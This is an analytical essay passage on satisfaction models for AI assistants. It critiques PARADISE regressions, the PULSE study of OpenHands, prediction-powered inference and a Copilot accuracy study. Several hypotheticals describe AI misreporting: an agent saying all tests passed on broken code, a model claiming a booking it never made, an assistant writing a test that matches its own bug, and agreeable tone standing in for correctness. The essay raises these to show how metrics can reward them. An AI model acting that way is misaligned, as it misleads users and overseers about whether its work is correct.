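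To test the model, the researchers had it pick the higher-rated conversation in each of 5,423 pairs. For each of 76 users, they trained it on other people's conversations before testing it on that user's. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Spread across users (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction dynamics only | 68.20% | 16.10 points |
| Language model reading the transcript | 70.04% | 20.14 points |
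| Both combined | 80.17% | 17.10 points |

The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). They made different predictions on 38.7% of pairs, so combining them could help. Dynamics did better on brainstorming (74.4% against 67.5%), and the language model did better on accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%).

The comparison probably understates what a language model could do, because the random forest learned from ratings while the researchers only adjusted the language model's prompt. The language model also answered with a whole number from 1 to 5, so it probably gave many pairs the same score. Some of the combined model's gain may come from breaking those ties.

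Gooding and Grefenstette also examined the signals one at a time, allowing for differences between users. Each additional turn was associated with a rating 0.076 points lower, or about 0.4 points over five turns. The effect was similar in five of the six largest task categories, including casual chat, where a long conversation might seem like a good sign. Brainstorming showed no significant linear effect. The participants were recruited, so they may have had less reason than ordinary users to keep chatting for enjoyment.

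Ten more seconds of delay per assistant turn was associated with a rating about 0.18 points higher, perhaps because slower turns contained fuller answers. Satisfaction was highest at an intermediate gap between turns.

Repetition was among the most consistent predictors of low ratings. The researchers measured the similarity between the assistant's two most alike replies, and an increase of 0.1 was associated with a rating half a point lower. An assistant that repeats itself is often stuck, but it may also be holding to a correct answer that the user disputes. A model with this predictor would lower the score in both cases.

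Some of the other signs are easy to misread. "Model adherence to goal" is a distance, so its positive coefficient means that people were more satisfied when replies were further from their stated goal. The paper describes more cohesive conversations as more satisfying, but the coefficient on cohesion is negative. An analyst should check how a feature is calculated before explaining its sign. Some of these features also require a written goal from the user, which most chat logs lack.

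None of these predictors measures correctness. "The train leaves at 6pm" and "The train leaves at 8pm" would have nearly the same embedding, so the model would receive almost the same input whether the conversation ended with the right time or the wrong one.

### What can stand in for kappa

The original PARADISE paper allowed researchers to replace kappa with another measure of success suited to the task. For a chat assistant, the choice depends on what users ask for.

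Programming comes closest to having an answer key, because a test compares what the code does with what it should do. A passing test is good evidence only about the cases it covers, and it is weaker evidence if the assistant wrote the test. An assistant that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year may write both a faulty calendar function and a test that the function passes.

A support desk can treat a problem as solved if the customer doesn't reopen the ticket within, say, two weeks. This measures what happened after the first impression, but a ticket also stays closed if the customer gives up or phones instead. And if the assistant wrongly refused a refund, the customer may never learn of the mistake.

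*Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) proposed similar signals for Amazon's Alexa but left them for future work. Music that plays for 30 seconds would count as a success, as would a route that the driver leaves unchanged for 15 seconds or a booking that the customer doesn't cancel within five minutes. Such short windows catch obvious mistakes but can miss ones that people notice later, such as a flight booked for the wrong date.

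Expert grades can cover almost any kind of request, but they are expensive. An operator using a linear model doesn't need to grade every conversation. The operator can estimate the weight on correctness from a sample of conversations that have both a rating and a grade. Comparing two versions of the assistant then requires only each version's average grade on a random sample, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. But the model can't score an individual conversation properly without a grade or some other estimate of correctness. Graders should not see the user's reaction, since a grateful reply could make a doubtful answer look better.

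The cheapest substitute is to ask users whether the assistant did what they wanted. Alexa did this for a small sample of requests with the question "Did I answer your question?" Of 7,447 responses that Park and colleagues examined, 4,729 were a clear yes or no, and trained annotators' judgements of satisfaction agreed with 97.4% of these. Agreement was high partly because most of the answers were positive, since Alexa didn't ask people who had interrupted it to make it stop. The agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a user and an annotator could both be satisfied with a wrong weather forecast.

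### Believing the task is done

A user's belief that the task succeeded is the weakest substitute for kappa because it fails when the user doesn't notice a wrong answer, which is when an operator most needs a separate measure. In the 1998 TOOT experiment, callers reported success in all 27 conversations that had succeeded and in 12 that had not. The equation that used perceived completion gave those 12 conversations full credit.

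One of TOOT's tasks shows how this can affect a comparison between versions. Callers had to find the weekend train from New York to Philadelphia closest to 4pm, and seven trains matched the search. One version read out the first three, which happened to include the right one. The other described the earliest and the latest and offered to list the rest. Mean kappa was 1 for the first version and 0.65 for the second (p < .01). Litman and colleagues report no other significant difference on this task, so the errors did not show up clearly in either satisfaction or perceived success. However, with only six callers per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

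Callers' belief that they had completed the task still predicts satisfaction well, and in the early studies it often replaced kappa as a predictor. Walker and colleagues explain that perceived completion entered the 1998 ELVIS equation instead of kappa because callers' perceptions sometimes differed from kappa. When they pooled the ELVIS and TOOT data, perceived completion, recognition and elapsed time were again the significant predictors.

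This is partly because belief and satisfaction are both opinions given by the same person at the same time. TOOT's callers reported on one web page whether they had completed the task and whether it had been easy to find the schedule they wanted. Anyone who believed they had found the right train would tend to answer both questions favourably. The second answer counted towards the satisfaction total, so the predictor and the label overlapped.

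Kappa also sometimes barely varied, which limited how much it could explain. In the 36-conversation ELVIS experiment, callers completed the task 33 times. Kappa was close to 1 in both of Hajdinjak and Mihelič's experiments. When they predicted the four survey items about how the system handled the dialogue, perceived completion entered the first equation and kappa did not, while only kappa entered the second. A non-significant kappa is therefore poor evidence that users don't care about correct answers. It may mean that there were too few errors to measure the effect, or that users didn't know about them.

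### Predicting completion automatically

Hastie and colleagues tried to do without both the answer key and the survey question. More than half of their calls (694 of 1,242) concerned trips that callers had chosen themselves, so, as in ordinary chat, no experimenter had fixed the right answer. They classified each call as a failure, a completed flight itinerary, or a flight itinerary with a hotel or car. They based these classes on the task's requirements and the caller's view of whether the task was complete.

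A program labelled each system utterance by its purpose, such as offering a flight or acknowledging a booking, and was right about 96% of the time. A decision tree then used counts of these labels to predict the class. If the system had asked about or offered a hotel or car, the tree predicted the fullest level of completion. If it hadn't, but had acknowledged a flight booking, the tree predicted a flight only. Otherwise the tree usually predicted failure, particularly if the system had asked for the whole trip more than once, which suggested that the call had started over.

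The tree classified 85% of calls correctly, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common class. With two classes, completed or not, it reached 92%, but always guessing "completed" would have been right for 85%.

Even at this accuracy, the predicted classes worked less well than the hand-labelled ones. With the hand-labelled classes, predicted satisfaction had a correlation of 0.614 with reported satisfaction in calls held back for testing. When Hastie and colleagues used the predicted classes instead, the correlation fell to 0.484, and the share of variance explained fell from about 38% to 23%.

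The method also depends on the system's own account of what it did. The travel systems used fixed templates, so an acknowledgement was a fairly reliable sign of a booking, though not necessarily of the right one. A language model can write "I've booked your flight" without having booked anything. If an operator predicts completion from such sentences, a false report of success will raise the score and make the assistant appear more correct and more honest than it is. Confirmation from the airline's booking system would be much more reliable evidence.

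### What happens without a correctness term

Suppose that users' satisfaction follows this equation:

Satisfaction = 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × agreeable tone + noise

The numbers are invented, and all variables are in standard deviations. Correctness and tone are uncorrelated, so knowing how agreeable an answer sounds doesn't help predict whether it is right. A model with both predictors explains 0.3² + 0.5² = 34% of the variance in satisfaction, and a model with only tone explains 25%. An analyst with only the tone model could not tell that correctness accounts for some of the unexplained variance.

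Now the operator tests a new version that scores 0.4 standard deviations higher on tone and 0.5 lower on correctness. If 80% of the old version's answers were right, one standard deviation of correctness is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, or 40 percentage points, so correctness falls by 20 points and only 60% of the new version's answers are right.

| | Effect of correctness | Effect of tone | Change in satisfaction |
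|---|---|---|---|
| What users report | 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 | 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Model with tone only | none | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Model with both | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.05 |

The tone-only model predicts four times the real improvement. It has no term for correctness, so the fall in correctness cannot lower its score. Collecting more ratings would not fix this, because the model's weight on tone is already correct.

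The error grows if correctness and tone were positively correlated in the conversations used to fit the model, perhaps because the assistant sounded most agreeable when the questions were easy. With a correlation of 0.3, the tone-only model's weight on tone would include part of the effect of correctness. That weight would be 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59, and the model would show a rise of about 0.24.

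Restoring the correctness term makes the model predict a rise of 0.05, which is what users report. Users' belief that the task is done would not adequately replace this term, because if they don't notice the additional errors, their belief stays the same while correctness falls.

The validity gap remains, because even the accurate model gives a higher score to a version that gets 20 more answers wrong in every hundred. The weight of 0.3 comes from users' reactions, and users can react only to errors they notice. If they noticed more errors and the weight were 0.6, the same version would lower satisfaction by 0.10. The new version scores higher whenever the weight is below 0.4, although the weight has no effect on how many of its answers are wrong. An operator could set a higher weight by hand, but the result would no longer be a prediction of satisfaction, and the operator would have to justify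 the weight by the harm that wrong answers do.

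## Fitting the model and comparing versions of an assistant

With a label and a set of predictors, an operator can fit the model and use it to compare one version of an assistant with the next. Fitting the model is easy. It is harder to know whether the weights will stay accurate after the next release and how much precision the predictions add to a comparison.

### The fitting procedure

The operator first converts the label and every predictor to Z-scores, which makes the weights comparable. The operator must standardize later conversations with the means and standard deviations from the fitting data. If the operator recalculated them every month, a linear model's average score would be zero every month, no matter how much the assistant had changed.

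Next, the operator looks for predictors that nearly duplicate each other. Hajdinjak and Mihelič drop one of any pair whose correlation is stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, and keep the one more significantly related to satisfaction. They do this because regression can't reliably separate the effects of near-duplicates. If two predictors were identical, weights of 0.3 and 0.3 would predict exactly as well as 0.9 and −0.3, and with near-duplicates, a few unusual conversations can determine which weights the regression produces. Calculating the correlation for every pair is worthwhile because some near-duplicates are hard to guess. In both weather-service experiments, for example, the number of help messages had a correlation of 0.7 with the number of times the system failed to respond.

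Backward elimination then removes predictors that contribute little. At each step, the analyst finds the predictor whose removal would increase the sum of squared errors least, and removes it if the increase is no more than F × (sum of squared errors) / (conversations − predictors), where F is a constant, typically between 2 and 4. With 105 conversations, five predictors, a sum of squared errors of 50 and F = 2, the limit is 2 × 50 / 100 = 1. Hajdinjak and Mihelič used F = 2, which is lenient because a predictor with a p-value of about 0.16 can stay in the model.

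The fourth step is to test the model on users and dates that are not in the fitting data. Each user's conversations should all go into either the fitting data or the test data. Otherwise, a flexible model can learn that a certain kind of terse message comes from someone who always gives three stars, and it will seem more accurate than it is. Testing on a later month shows whether the weights still work when people's requests change. Without such tests, overfitting can go unnoticed, and this risk also applies to the 2026 Copilot study.

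The operator then converts predictions back to the rating scale by multiplying by the standard deviation of the ratings and adding their mean. This is useful because people can understand a prediction such as 29 out of 40, but it doesn't change R-squared. Hajdinjak and Mihelič argue that converting makes predictions more accurate, but they measure error as a fraction of the true value. Suppose survey totals have a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, and the model predicts 29 for a caller who gave 30. The one-point error is 3% of the caller's total. In Z-scores the same error is 50%, because the prediction is 0.2 and the true value is 0.4.

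Finally, the operator should refit the model after each release, and the same weather service shows why.

### Two equations with nothing in common

Hajdinjak and Mihelič fitted a model to the same survey total twice, once for each version of their service. In the first experiment a hidden person managed the dialogue, and in the second a program did.

| | First version (76 users) | Second version (68 users) |
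|---|---|---|
| Predictors and weights | "no data" replies −0.69, replies steering the caller to available data −0.16 | share of replies that checked earlier information −0.30, mean time per task −0.23, kappa 0.18 |
| Variance explained, all users | 44% | 18% |
| Variance explained without outliers | 58% | 26% |

The two equations share no predictor. An operator who had kept the first equation would have scored the second version mostly on its "no data" replies, which were no longer significantly related to satisfaction. The equations for the four survey items about dialogue handling also share no predictor.

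The new dialogue manager may have changed what mattered to callers, as Hajdinjak and Mihelič think, but with samples this small, some of the predictors in the equation would change anyway. With about 60 callers left after outliers were removed, the standard error of a weight in the second equation is roughly 0.11, so the true weight on kappa could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. Backward elimination adds to the problem because a small difference in a predictor's strength can decide whether it stays in the equation. For example, mean time per task was a significant predictor of the four-item total in the second experiment, but the procedure removed it.

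Outliers mattered about as much as the choice of predictors. The researchers raised the first R-squared from 44% to 58% by removing roughly a tenth of the observations. Removing outliers also raised R-squared for the four-item total, from 39% to 59% in the first experiment and from 34% to 46% in the second. This is common in regression but unsuitable for monitoring, because the unrated conversations will contain equally strange cases and have no ratings by which to identify them. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to how the model will perform in use.

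### When weights carry over

Weights seem to transfer best between systems that fail in the same way. Speech recognition had a weight of about 0.5 for both ELVIS and TOOT, which had different tasks but both often misrecognised what callers said. Hajdinjak and Mihelič used a person instead of a speech recogniser and did not get the familiar equation. They also cite a 1999 finding by Walker, Borland and Kamm that the significant predictors can change as a speech recogniser improves. Likewise, if an AI assistant stops making a common mistake, an old predictor may become useless, but a satisfaction model fitted earlier will still use it.

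Models also transfer unevenly between people. The accuracy of Gooding and Grefenstette's conversation-dynamics model had a standard deviation of 16 points across users, so for someone one standard deviation below the average, it did little better than chance. Some of that spread is noise, because each user contributed only about 70 pairs, but if the pairs were independent, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points. A model that works on average may therefore be nearly useless for some groups, and an operator should check its errors separately for new and experienced users, for each language and for each kind of task.

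Such checks need fresh ratings. With 150 ratings from a new release, an observed correlation of 0.29 between predictions and ratings has a margin of error of about ±0.15. That is precise enough to detect that a model has stopped working altogether, but not that it has become slightly worse.

### PULSE

Chen and colleagues' work on OpenHands is the most complete published use of a satisfaction model to compare versions of an AI agent. Their method is called PULSE (Prediction-powered User Label Synthesis and Evaluation). Their data cover more than 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 people, who had agreed to the collection of usage statistics. The median user sent 10 messages in a session. The 1,747 labelled sessions averaged 4.07 stars out of 5.

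The 15 predictors include the user's sentiment, the number of user messages, the type of task, seven possible faults of the agent and five actions in Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. The most important were sentiment and whether the agent pushed code to the repository, but no predictor was enough by itself.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, supplied nine of the 15 predictors by reading the user's messages. It was instructed to mark a fault, such as insufficient testing, only if those messages contained evidence of it. PULSE has measures of task progress, but its "testing" predictor would record no fault if an agent skipped the tests and the user didn't notice.

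Chen and colleagues compared three models trained on ratings with three language models that read the whole session and had seen no ratings.

| Method | Correlation with ratings | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 1.39 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 1.44 |
| o3 | 0.22 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | 2.52 |
| Claude 4 | 0.23 | 2.04 |

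The trained models' advantage is clearest in squared error, and much of it may come from being trained on ratings from OpenHands users, who rate generously. A judge whose ratings average 3 stars will be about one star too low on average, even if it ranks the sessions well. On correlation, o3 and Claude 4 nearly matched logistic regression. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

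The best correlation, 0.29, corresponds to 8% of the variance in ratings. Chen and colleagues calculated it by five-fold cross-validation. They fitted the model on four fifths of the sessions, predicted the ratings for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every session had a prediction from a model fitted without that session. They don't mention keeping each person's sessions in the same fold, so the model may be somewhat less accurate for new users.

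### Three case studies

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent, ran each test for two to three weeks, and collected at least 150 ratings per version. In the first case study, they changed the underlying language model in two separate tests. In the second, they had the agent write a task list and show it to the user. In the third, they had the agent summarise the older parts of a conversation after 80 steps instead of 120, to save about half a cent per step.

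The table gives the differences in satisfaction with 95% confidence intervals. The last column adds predictions for unrated sessions.

| Change | Ratings only | Ratings and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No plan to visible plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
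| Memory setting | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

On a five-star scale, 5% is about a fifth or a quarter of a star. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model matters more to users than the software around it, and that the cheaper memory setting saves money without making users less satisfied. The second conclusion is weak because the result was not significant and its interval reaches 13%, so the difference could still be substantial. The appendix also labels the 120-step setting as the treatment, in which case a positive number would count against the cheaper setting. A small offline check was more reassuring. The agent solved 16 of 22 programming problems with the 80-step setting and 15 with the 120-step setting.

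The predictors did less to explain the results. GPT-5 users sent about 13.5 messages per session, compared with 19.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 users, and Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 users gave up earlier. But users who saw a plan also sent fewer messages (13.2, compared with 19.2 without one), and they gave higher ratings. GPT-5 users also gave fewer signs of being misunderstood (18% of sessions, compared with 28%) and of receiving incomplete work (35%, compared with 46%), although they were less satisfied. They may have had fewer complaints or left before making them.

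Chen and colleagues also compared user ratings with seven benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that are scored automatically. They matched each benchmark to the most similar group of user sessions. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 in four of the seven groups. The largest conflict was in writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark and 17.9% lower with users.

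Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between benchmark and rating differences for the two Claude models, and a weak negative one for Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-5 (−0.18 in their table, −0.11 in the text). The negative correlation is doubtful, because the seven pairs of numbers in the table give about +0.30. Without the sessions on repairing automated builds, they would give about −0.35. Seven points are too few to settle the question, and some groups had as few as 35 ratings, which implies a margin of error of roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. The individual disagreements between benchmarks and ratings are more informative than the correlation, but they don't show which is right, because benchmarks leave out most of what it is like to work with an agent and users can miss faults that a test would catch.

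### How predictions can narrow an interval

The last column of the case-study table comes from prediction-powered inference, a way to combine a few real labels with many predicted ones. Simply treating predictions as ratings is unsafe. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, an interval based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value. PULSE uses a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, which estimates the average rating as follows:

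Estimate = mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose 150 rated sessions average 4.10 stars. The model's predictions average 4.05 for those sessions and 3.95 for 3,000 unrated sessions. By the model's predictions, the rated sessions were 0.10 stars better than the unrated ones. With λ = 1, the estimate falls by that difference to 4.00, while with λ = 0 the predictions have no effect and the estimate stays at 4.10.

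If the rated sessions are a random sample, the two average predictions differ only by chance. The bracket is zero on average, and adding any multiple of it introduces no bias, even if the model is poor. The choice of λ affects only the variance of the estimate:

Variance = σ²/n + λ²τ²(1/n + 1/N) − 2λc/n

Here n and N are the numbers of rated and unrated sessions, σ and τ are the standard deviations of ratings and predictions, and c is the covariance between the two. The first term is the usual uncertainty of an average. The second is noise that the predictions bring in, and the third is the chance variation they cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best value, λ = c / (τ²(1 + n/N)), and substituting it leaves

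Variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and ratings.

In the example, let σ be 1.2, τ be 0.35 and ρ be 0.29, as in PULSE. Then c is 0.29 × 1.2 × 0.35 = 0.122, λ is 0.95, and the estimate is 4.01. The variance falls by 0.29² × 3,000/3,150, or 8%. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the 95% interval shrinks by 4%, from ±0.192 to ±0.184. The 3,000 predictions narrow the interval about as much as 13 extra ratings would.

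Collecting more unrated sessions would hardly help. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when unrated cases are plentiful, predictions reduce the number of labels a study needs by a fraction of about ρ². The same reduction applies when comparing two versions, where the variances of the two averages add. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 stars, an operator would need about 565 ratings per version without predictions and 517 with them. At a 5% response rate, that is a useful but modest saving of roughly 1,000 conversations per version.

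With few ratings, predictions can make the estimate worse, because the operator must estimate λ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that predictions help only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of ratings. A correlation of 0.29 meets this threshold with about 28 ratings, while the 0.14 that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached in PULSE would need about 106.

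### Why PULSE reports 40% instead of 4%

Chen and colleagues report that predictions narrowed their intervals by 39.5% on average. Under the formula, a reduction that large requires a correlation of about 0.8. None of the satisfaction models for real systems described so far has a correlation near that. Even the 1998 ELVIS equation, which explained 38% of the variance, would narrow an interval by only about 21%.

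| Test | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 17.6% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 26% |
| Planning | 4.2% | 50.9% | 65% |
| Memory setting | 2.8% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| Average | 4.0% | 19.0% | 39.5% |
| Expected from the overall correlation | 2.9% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

Logistic regression narrows the intervals by roughly as much as the theory predicts. The random forest narrows them about nine times as much as predicted, although its correlation with the ratings is only slightly higher. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation between tests to how well the model explains the sessions in each. However, to narrow an interval by 61.5% or 65%, the forest's predictions would need a correlation above 0.9 with the ratings in those tests, but their cross-validated correlation over all rated sessions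 is 0.29. A difference in the number of ratings can't explain the pattern either, because it would have narrowed the intervals for logistic regression just as much.

The most likely explanation is that the random forest was trained on the same ratings it was then used to predict. Chen and colleagues used one model for all the tests. They describe cross-validation for the accuracy figures but do not state whether the interval calculation also used predictions from models trained without the session's rating. If they trained the forest on all 1,747 labelled sessions and then applied it to some of the same sessions, its predictions would be partly copied from the known ratings. Each tree in a random forest is trained on a random resample that contains any given session about 63% of the time. Unless the analyst limits the trees' growth, a tree trained on a session can often reproduce its rating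 almost exactly, so a correlation above 0.9 on the training data would be unsurprising. Logistic regression with 15 predictors can't reproduce 1,747 individual ratings this way, so using the same sessions for training and prediction would barely change its intervals.

Statisticians call this double-dipping. In the extreme case, a model reproduces every training rating exactly, so its errors on rated sessions are all zero. The interval is then calculated as if the model were just as accurate on unrated sessions, which makes it tiny. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect with housing prices. Reusing the training data made the intervals too narrow, so they contained the true value less often than they should have.

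The standard remedy is that of Zrnic and Candès (2023), who in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* divide the labelled cases into, say, ten folds and train ten models, each without one fold. Each labelled case gets its prediction from the model that did not see it, and each unlabelled case gets the average of all ten. Every rating then helps to train the predictor and to correct it, but never corrects a model trained on that rating. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) analyses the same kind of cross-fitting. PULSE's five-fold predictions would have been suitable, so Chen and colleagues may have used them. If they did, the 40% needs another explanation, and none is apparent. Recalculating the intervals with those predictions would settle the question.

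The memory test, where the forest gained only 5.5%, doesn't quite fit the pattern. Its ratings might have arrived after training, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether they did.

Until someone recalculates the intervals, the ratings-only column is safer to use. It supports the finding that users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5. The other two significant results, for the newer Claude model and for visible plans, depend on the narrow intervals. If predictions narrowed the ratings-only intervals by only 4%, the intervals for both results would still include zero. Both effects may well be real, but 150 ratings per version were probably too few to detect them. An operator who uses the method with a similar model should expect a gain of about 4%.

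### What the correction assumes

Even a correctly calculated interval depends on the assumption that rated and unrated conversations are alike. Song and colleagues list this assumption first among the method's requirements, since errors measured on rated conversations can't be used to correct predictions for a different population.

Suppose that 70% of users are satisfied, and that 6% of satisfied users leave a rating but only 3% of dissatisfied ones do. Among those who rate, 82% are satisfied. If the log contains no other clue to who was satisfied, the model will predict 82% for the users who didn't rate too. Its average prediction matches the average rating, so the correction is zero, and the estimate stays 12 points too high no matter how many conversations the operator adds.

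Reweighting can correct this when raters and non-raters differ in something the log records, such as the type of task. But when satisfaction itself affects whether users rate, as it does here, all the methods Song and colleagues examined gave biased estimates, including the plain average of the ratings.

The correction moves the estimate towards the average rating users would give, whatever their reasons, so it also does nothing to align ratings with correctness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may not fully capture the quality of an agent's work and suggest adding measures such as whether the agent resolved the issue.

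The correction can reward wrong answers. Suppose that in 30 of 150 rated sessions, the agent delivers broken code and says that all tests passed. The model predicts 4.0 stars for these sessions because the agent pushed no code, but the users believe the agent and give an average of 4.8. With λ = 1, the correction for these sessions raises the version's estimated satisfaction by 30/150 × 0.8, or 0.16 stars. It treats the 0.8-star gap as prediction error, even though the lower predictions better reflected the quality of the code.

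## Whether satisfied users received correct answers

Measuring how often satisfied users received wrong answers requires both a user rating and a correctness check for the same answers. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, collected both for GitHub Copilot and fitted a PARADISE equation to the satisfaction ratings.

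### Programmers, Copilot and privacy rules

The study concerns non-functional requirements (the NFR of the title), which apply to a program as a whole, such as keeping records secure. Two experts derived 148 of them from HIPAA, the US rules on the privacy of health information. The researchers hired 49 programmers to use Copilot to work out whether the medical records program iTrust met these requirements. After discarding low-quality work, they had 34 conversations averaging 12 turns.

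For each requirement, Copilot rated the code's compliance on a four-level scale from "satisfied" to "denied", explained the rating, and listed the relevant files and lines. The programmers rated their agreement with each part on a four-point scale, where 3 means "agree" and 4 means "strongly agree". Two experts assessed the same requirements independently and resolved disagreements through discussion.

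| Part of the answer | Mean agreement (out of 4) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of compliance | 3.27 | 0.438 | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.521 | 0.529 | 0.520 |
| Code location | 3.34 | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0.203 |

The last three columns compare Copilot with the experts. The programmers agreed with 91–94% of Copilot's assessments, and they agreed most often with the code locations, where it scored worst.

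One requirement was that the system have procedures for creating passwords. Copilot cited ResetPasswordAction.java, which resets passwords, and the participant strongly agreed. The file name looks right, and a programmer who doesn't know iTrust would have to read the code to learn that the file does something else.

The published F1 for code location can't be right if F1, precision and recall are all averages over the same requirements. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so for any one requirement it can't exceed their ordinary average. The same must hold after averaging over requirements, which limits F1 to about 0.147. A likely explanation is that the published average left out cases where Copilot named no correct location, for which F1 is undefined. If so, the true F1 is lower than the published one, and the gap between agreement and accuracy is larger.

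The reasoning score is also a poor measure of correctness. It comes from BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A sound reason that the experts didn't think of would score low, and a wrong reason worded like theirs could score high.

The compliance levels are the best evidence. If the recall of 0.418 is weighted by how common each level is, it equals the share of levels Copilot got right, about 42%. In that case, with 91% agreement, at least 91 − 42 = 49% of the assessments must have been wrong but accepted. This minimum counts "weakly satisfied" as wrong where the experts chose "satisfied", so not all of these errors were serious. A more accurate model would lower the figure, but it wouldn't make the remaining errors easier for the programmers to notice.

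### The missing correctness term

The survey totals on overall satisfaction averaged 31.3 with a standard deviation of 3.65. Starting from 21 candidate predictors and 32 conversations, backward elimination left three, all as Z-scores:

Satisfaction = −0.583 × words per reply − 0.485 × information-giving turns + 0.422 × proactive turns

Replies one standard deviation longer than average (about 105 words) were associated with a total satisfaction score roughly two points lower. The equation doesn't include task success, and Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that whether Copilot was right did not predict satisfaction.

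The dataset is too small to support that conclusion. With 32 conversations, 21 columns of random numbers would be expected to explain 21/31, or 68%, of the variance in satisfaction, and the 21 real predictors explained 73%. Chance therefore strongly affects which predictors remain after selection.

Task success was also the last predictor removed, with a p-value of .134. That implies a correlation with satisfaction of about 0.28, positive or negative, after controlling for the three remaining predictors. If the true correlation were that strong, a study with 32 conversations would fail to detect it about two-thirds of the time. Assuming the correlation was positive, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, which includes both no effect and a very large one.

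The result depends on the cut-off as well. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues removed every predictor with a p-value above .05. Under Hajdinjak and Mihelič's more lenient rule (F = 2), elimination would have stopped with ten predictors left in the equation, including task success. That equation would have supported the opposite conclusion, but it would be no more trustworthy, because ten predictors are too many for 32 conversations.

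"Task success" probably didn't measure correctness as the experts judged it. Its values run from 0.55 to 1.80, and kappa can't exceed 1, so it isn't plain kappa. Its mean of 0.95 would be close to perfect agreement on kappa's scale, but Copilot agreed poorly with the experts. Dropping the variable is therefore weak evidence about whether correctness matters to users.

The remaining predictors also have problems. The number of information-giving turns had a 0.98 correlation with the total number of turns, which the researchers had dropped as a near-duplicate. The negative weight on information-giving turns may therefore only mean that people disliked long conversations. Of the 36 proactive turns, 12 came from a single conversation.

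None of this affects the study's important finding, the comparison between agreement and expert judgement, which doesn't use the regression. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against optimising an agent for their equation, because the agent's wrong answers would become more convincing. The warning is still sound even though the regression is weak, since all three predictors describe how Copilot talked rather than whether it was right.

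### Satisfaction and success in older software

Researchers argued about the link between satisfaction and success long before chat assistants. For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law requested raw data from 386 studies so they could calculate the correlations themselves, and obtained usable data from 73. In the 39 studies that measured both effectiveness (mostly error rates and task completion) and satisfaction, the average correlation between the two was 0.164, give or take 0.062, so each accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the other.

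The relation was weak but fairly consistent, with a positive correlation in 86% of the studies. Error rates were about 13% with the interfaces people preferred and 18% with the others. Preference was therefore some evidence about errors, though an operator would need data from many users to detect the relation.

Six of the studies also asked participants how accurate they thought their own work was. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy averaged 0.22, which was not significantly different from zero, and ranged from −0.23 to 0.80 across studies. Six studies are too few for a firm conclusion, but they give little support for relying on users' beliefs about accuracy instead of checking it.

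Two years later, Sauro and Lewis, in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found much stronger relations in 90 usability tests, mostly from software companies:

| When users rated their satisfaction | Correlation with completing tasks | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|---|
| After each task | 0.51 | −0.44 |
| After the whole test | 0.24 | −0.16 |

Timing accounts for part of the disagreement. Sauro and Lewis think that many of the satisfaction measures in Hornbæk and Law's data were taken at the end of a test, and their own correlations for end-of-test measures are also low. By then, people may be rating the brand, their past experience with the product or the last thing that happened. On this evidence, a thumbs-up on a single answer should correlate with correctness better than a monthly survey does.

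The tasks also differed. Sauro and Lewis's tasks were things like loading paper into a printer or filing an expense report, and people usually know whether they have loaded the paper. Hornbæk and Law's sample also included writing essays, editing code and drafting privacy rules, which a person can finish but get wrong.

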